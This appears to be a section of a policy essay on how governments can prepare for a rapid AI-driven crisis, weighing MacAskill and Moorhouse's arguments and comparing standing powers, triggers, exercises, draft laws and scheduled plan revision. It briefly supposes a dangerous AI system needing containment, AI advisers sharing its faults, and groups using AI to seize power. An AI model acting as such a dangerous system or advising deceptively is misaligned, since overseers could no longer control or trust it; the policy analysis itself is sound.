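To show what much faster technological progress would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, and an atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been very different and much riskier. Human thought and parliamentary timetables would not speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through the real century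 while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against the view that the only problem that needs work now is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. On that view, if alignment fails, the other problems will not matter, and if it succeeds, aligned AI can solve them. They accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI will soon find new drugs far faster than people can, hiring more people to search for them now has limited value.

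Other problems will arrive before AI can help with them. A small group might use fairly capable AI to seize control of a country or a company, and would then control the more capable systems that came later. Some solutions take years however good the advice is, such as negotiating a treaty, setting up an institution or training officials. Whoever holds office when the explosion begins may also still be in office when it ends.

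Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows which country will develop superintelligence first. The United States and China could promise now that whichever does will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a government would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, and that the winner would have no reason to share afterwards. This works only if each side thinks it could well lose. A government that puts its own chance of winning at 80% would want a far larger share before agreeing. Both sides would also need to believe that the winner would keep its word, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is very hard to arrange.

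Applied to crisis plans, MacAskill and Moorhouse's reasoning suggests that governments should start now on legal powers, chains of command and agreements with other countries, which take years and depend little on what future AI can do. Detailed instructions for containing a system that nobody has built can wait, and AI may help to write them. But officials would then be taking advice about a dangerous AI system from another AI system, possibly from the same company and with the same faults. They should rely on that help mainly where people can check the answer, and test the software before an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that, when they wrote, American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best models available to the public.

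Their case rests on a thought experiment, and no past event tests it directly. It is also less useful if AI progress continues at about its present speed. Even then, treaties and laws would take years, so the advice to start on them early would still apply.

### Alternatives to a detailed plan

Governments can prepare in several ways without trying to write down the course of an emergency in advance.

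| Preparation | Earlier example | Main weakness in an AI crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Standing powers | South Korea's emergency approval of test kits | Companies may be unable to carry out the order |
| Triggers | Thresholds for the world's largest banks | Companies hold the measurements |
| Exercises | South Korea's rehearsal in December 2019 | Nobody may have to act on the findings |
| Draft laws | Britain's Coronavirus Act | Legislators must still agree in time |
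| Scheduled revision | The yearly influenza vaccine | Officials may postpone it |

Standing powers are laws that already let officials act. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest powers to demand data from companies quickly and to temporarily restrict their operations. These powers take the longest to obtain, which is a reason to start with them. They are of little use if a developer cannot quickly stop its own model, so Wilkinson and colleagues also want companies to build in a way to shut systems down. A government could abuse emergency powers by switching off the model of a company it disliked, so courts would need to be able to review each order within days.

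A trigger is a condition, agreed beforehand, that starts an action. After 2008, regulators began scoring the world's largest banks, and any bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that each advance in AI will look modest, so nobody will agree on when something serious has begun. They propose a trigger for AI, such as AI automating half of machine learning researchers' work. This would require a reliable way to measure that share, but AI companies largely choose what to reveal, whereas banks have to report their accounts. A trigger also has to oblige somebody to act, and the triggers in the 2016 American checklist did not.

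Exercises are the quickest way to find out whether two agencies both think they are in charge, or neither does. Officials can still ignore the findings, as they did after Alice and Cygnus. An AI exercise should begin with the first odd report from a company, rather than weeks into the emergency, as Cygnus and Crimson Contagion did. Short exercises several times a year would suit a fast-changing technology better than one large exercise every three years.

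Laws drafted in advance save time if the political will appears suddenly. Wilkinson and colleagues think a draft treaty should fix its main purpose and obligations in advance, consist of parts that governments can adapt to the crisis, and rely on existing enforcement bodies. The same approach suits national laws, as Britain's draft influenza bill showed. But Parliament had less than a week to examine the Coronavirus Act, so a government that keeps a draft ready should let legislators and the public debate it before an emergency.

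A government that had the powers, agreed the triggers, named the people who would use those powers and rehearsed it all would have a short plan, whatever it called it. The plan would leave out the long description of the threat. Officials still need part of that description, and scheduled revision is the best way to keep that part up to date. Influenza vaccination is a good model. Experts advising WHO meet twice a year, once for each hemisphere's winter, to choose the strains for the next vaccine. Almost everything else stays the same, including the factories, the approval process and the way doctors give the injection.

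An AI plan could work the same way. A few pages would describe what current systems can do, and those pages would expire after six months unless officials renewed them. If officials missed the deadline, everyone would at least know that those pages were no longer reliable.
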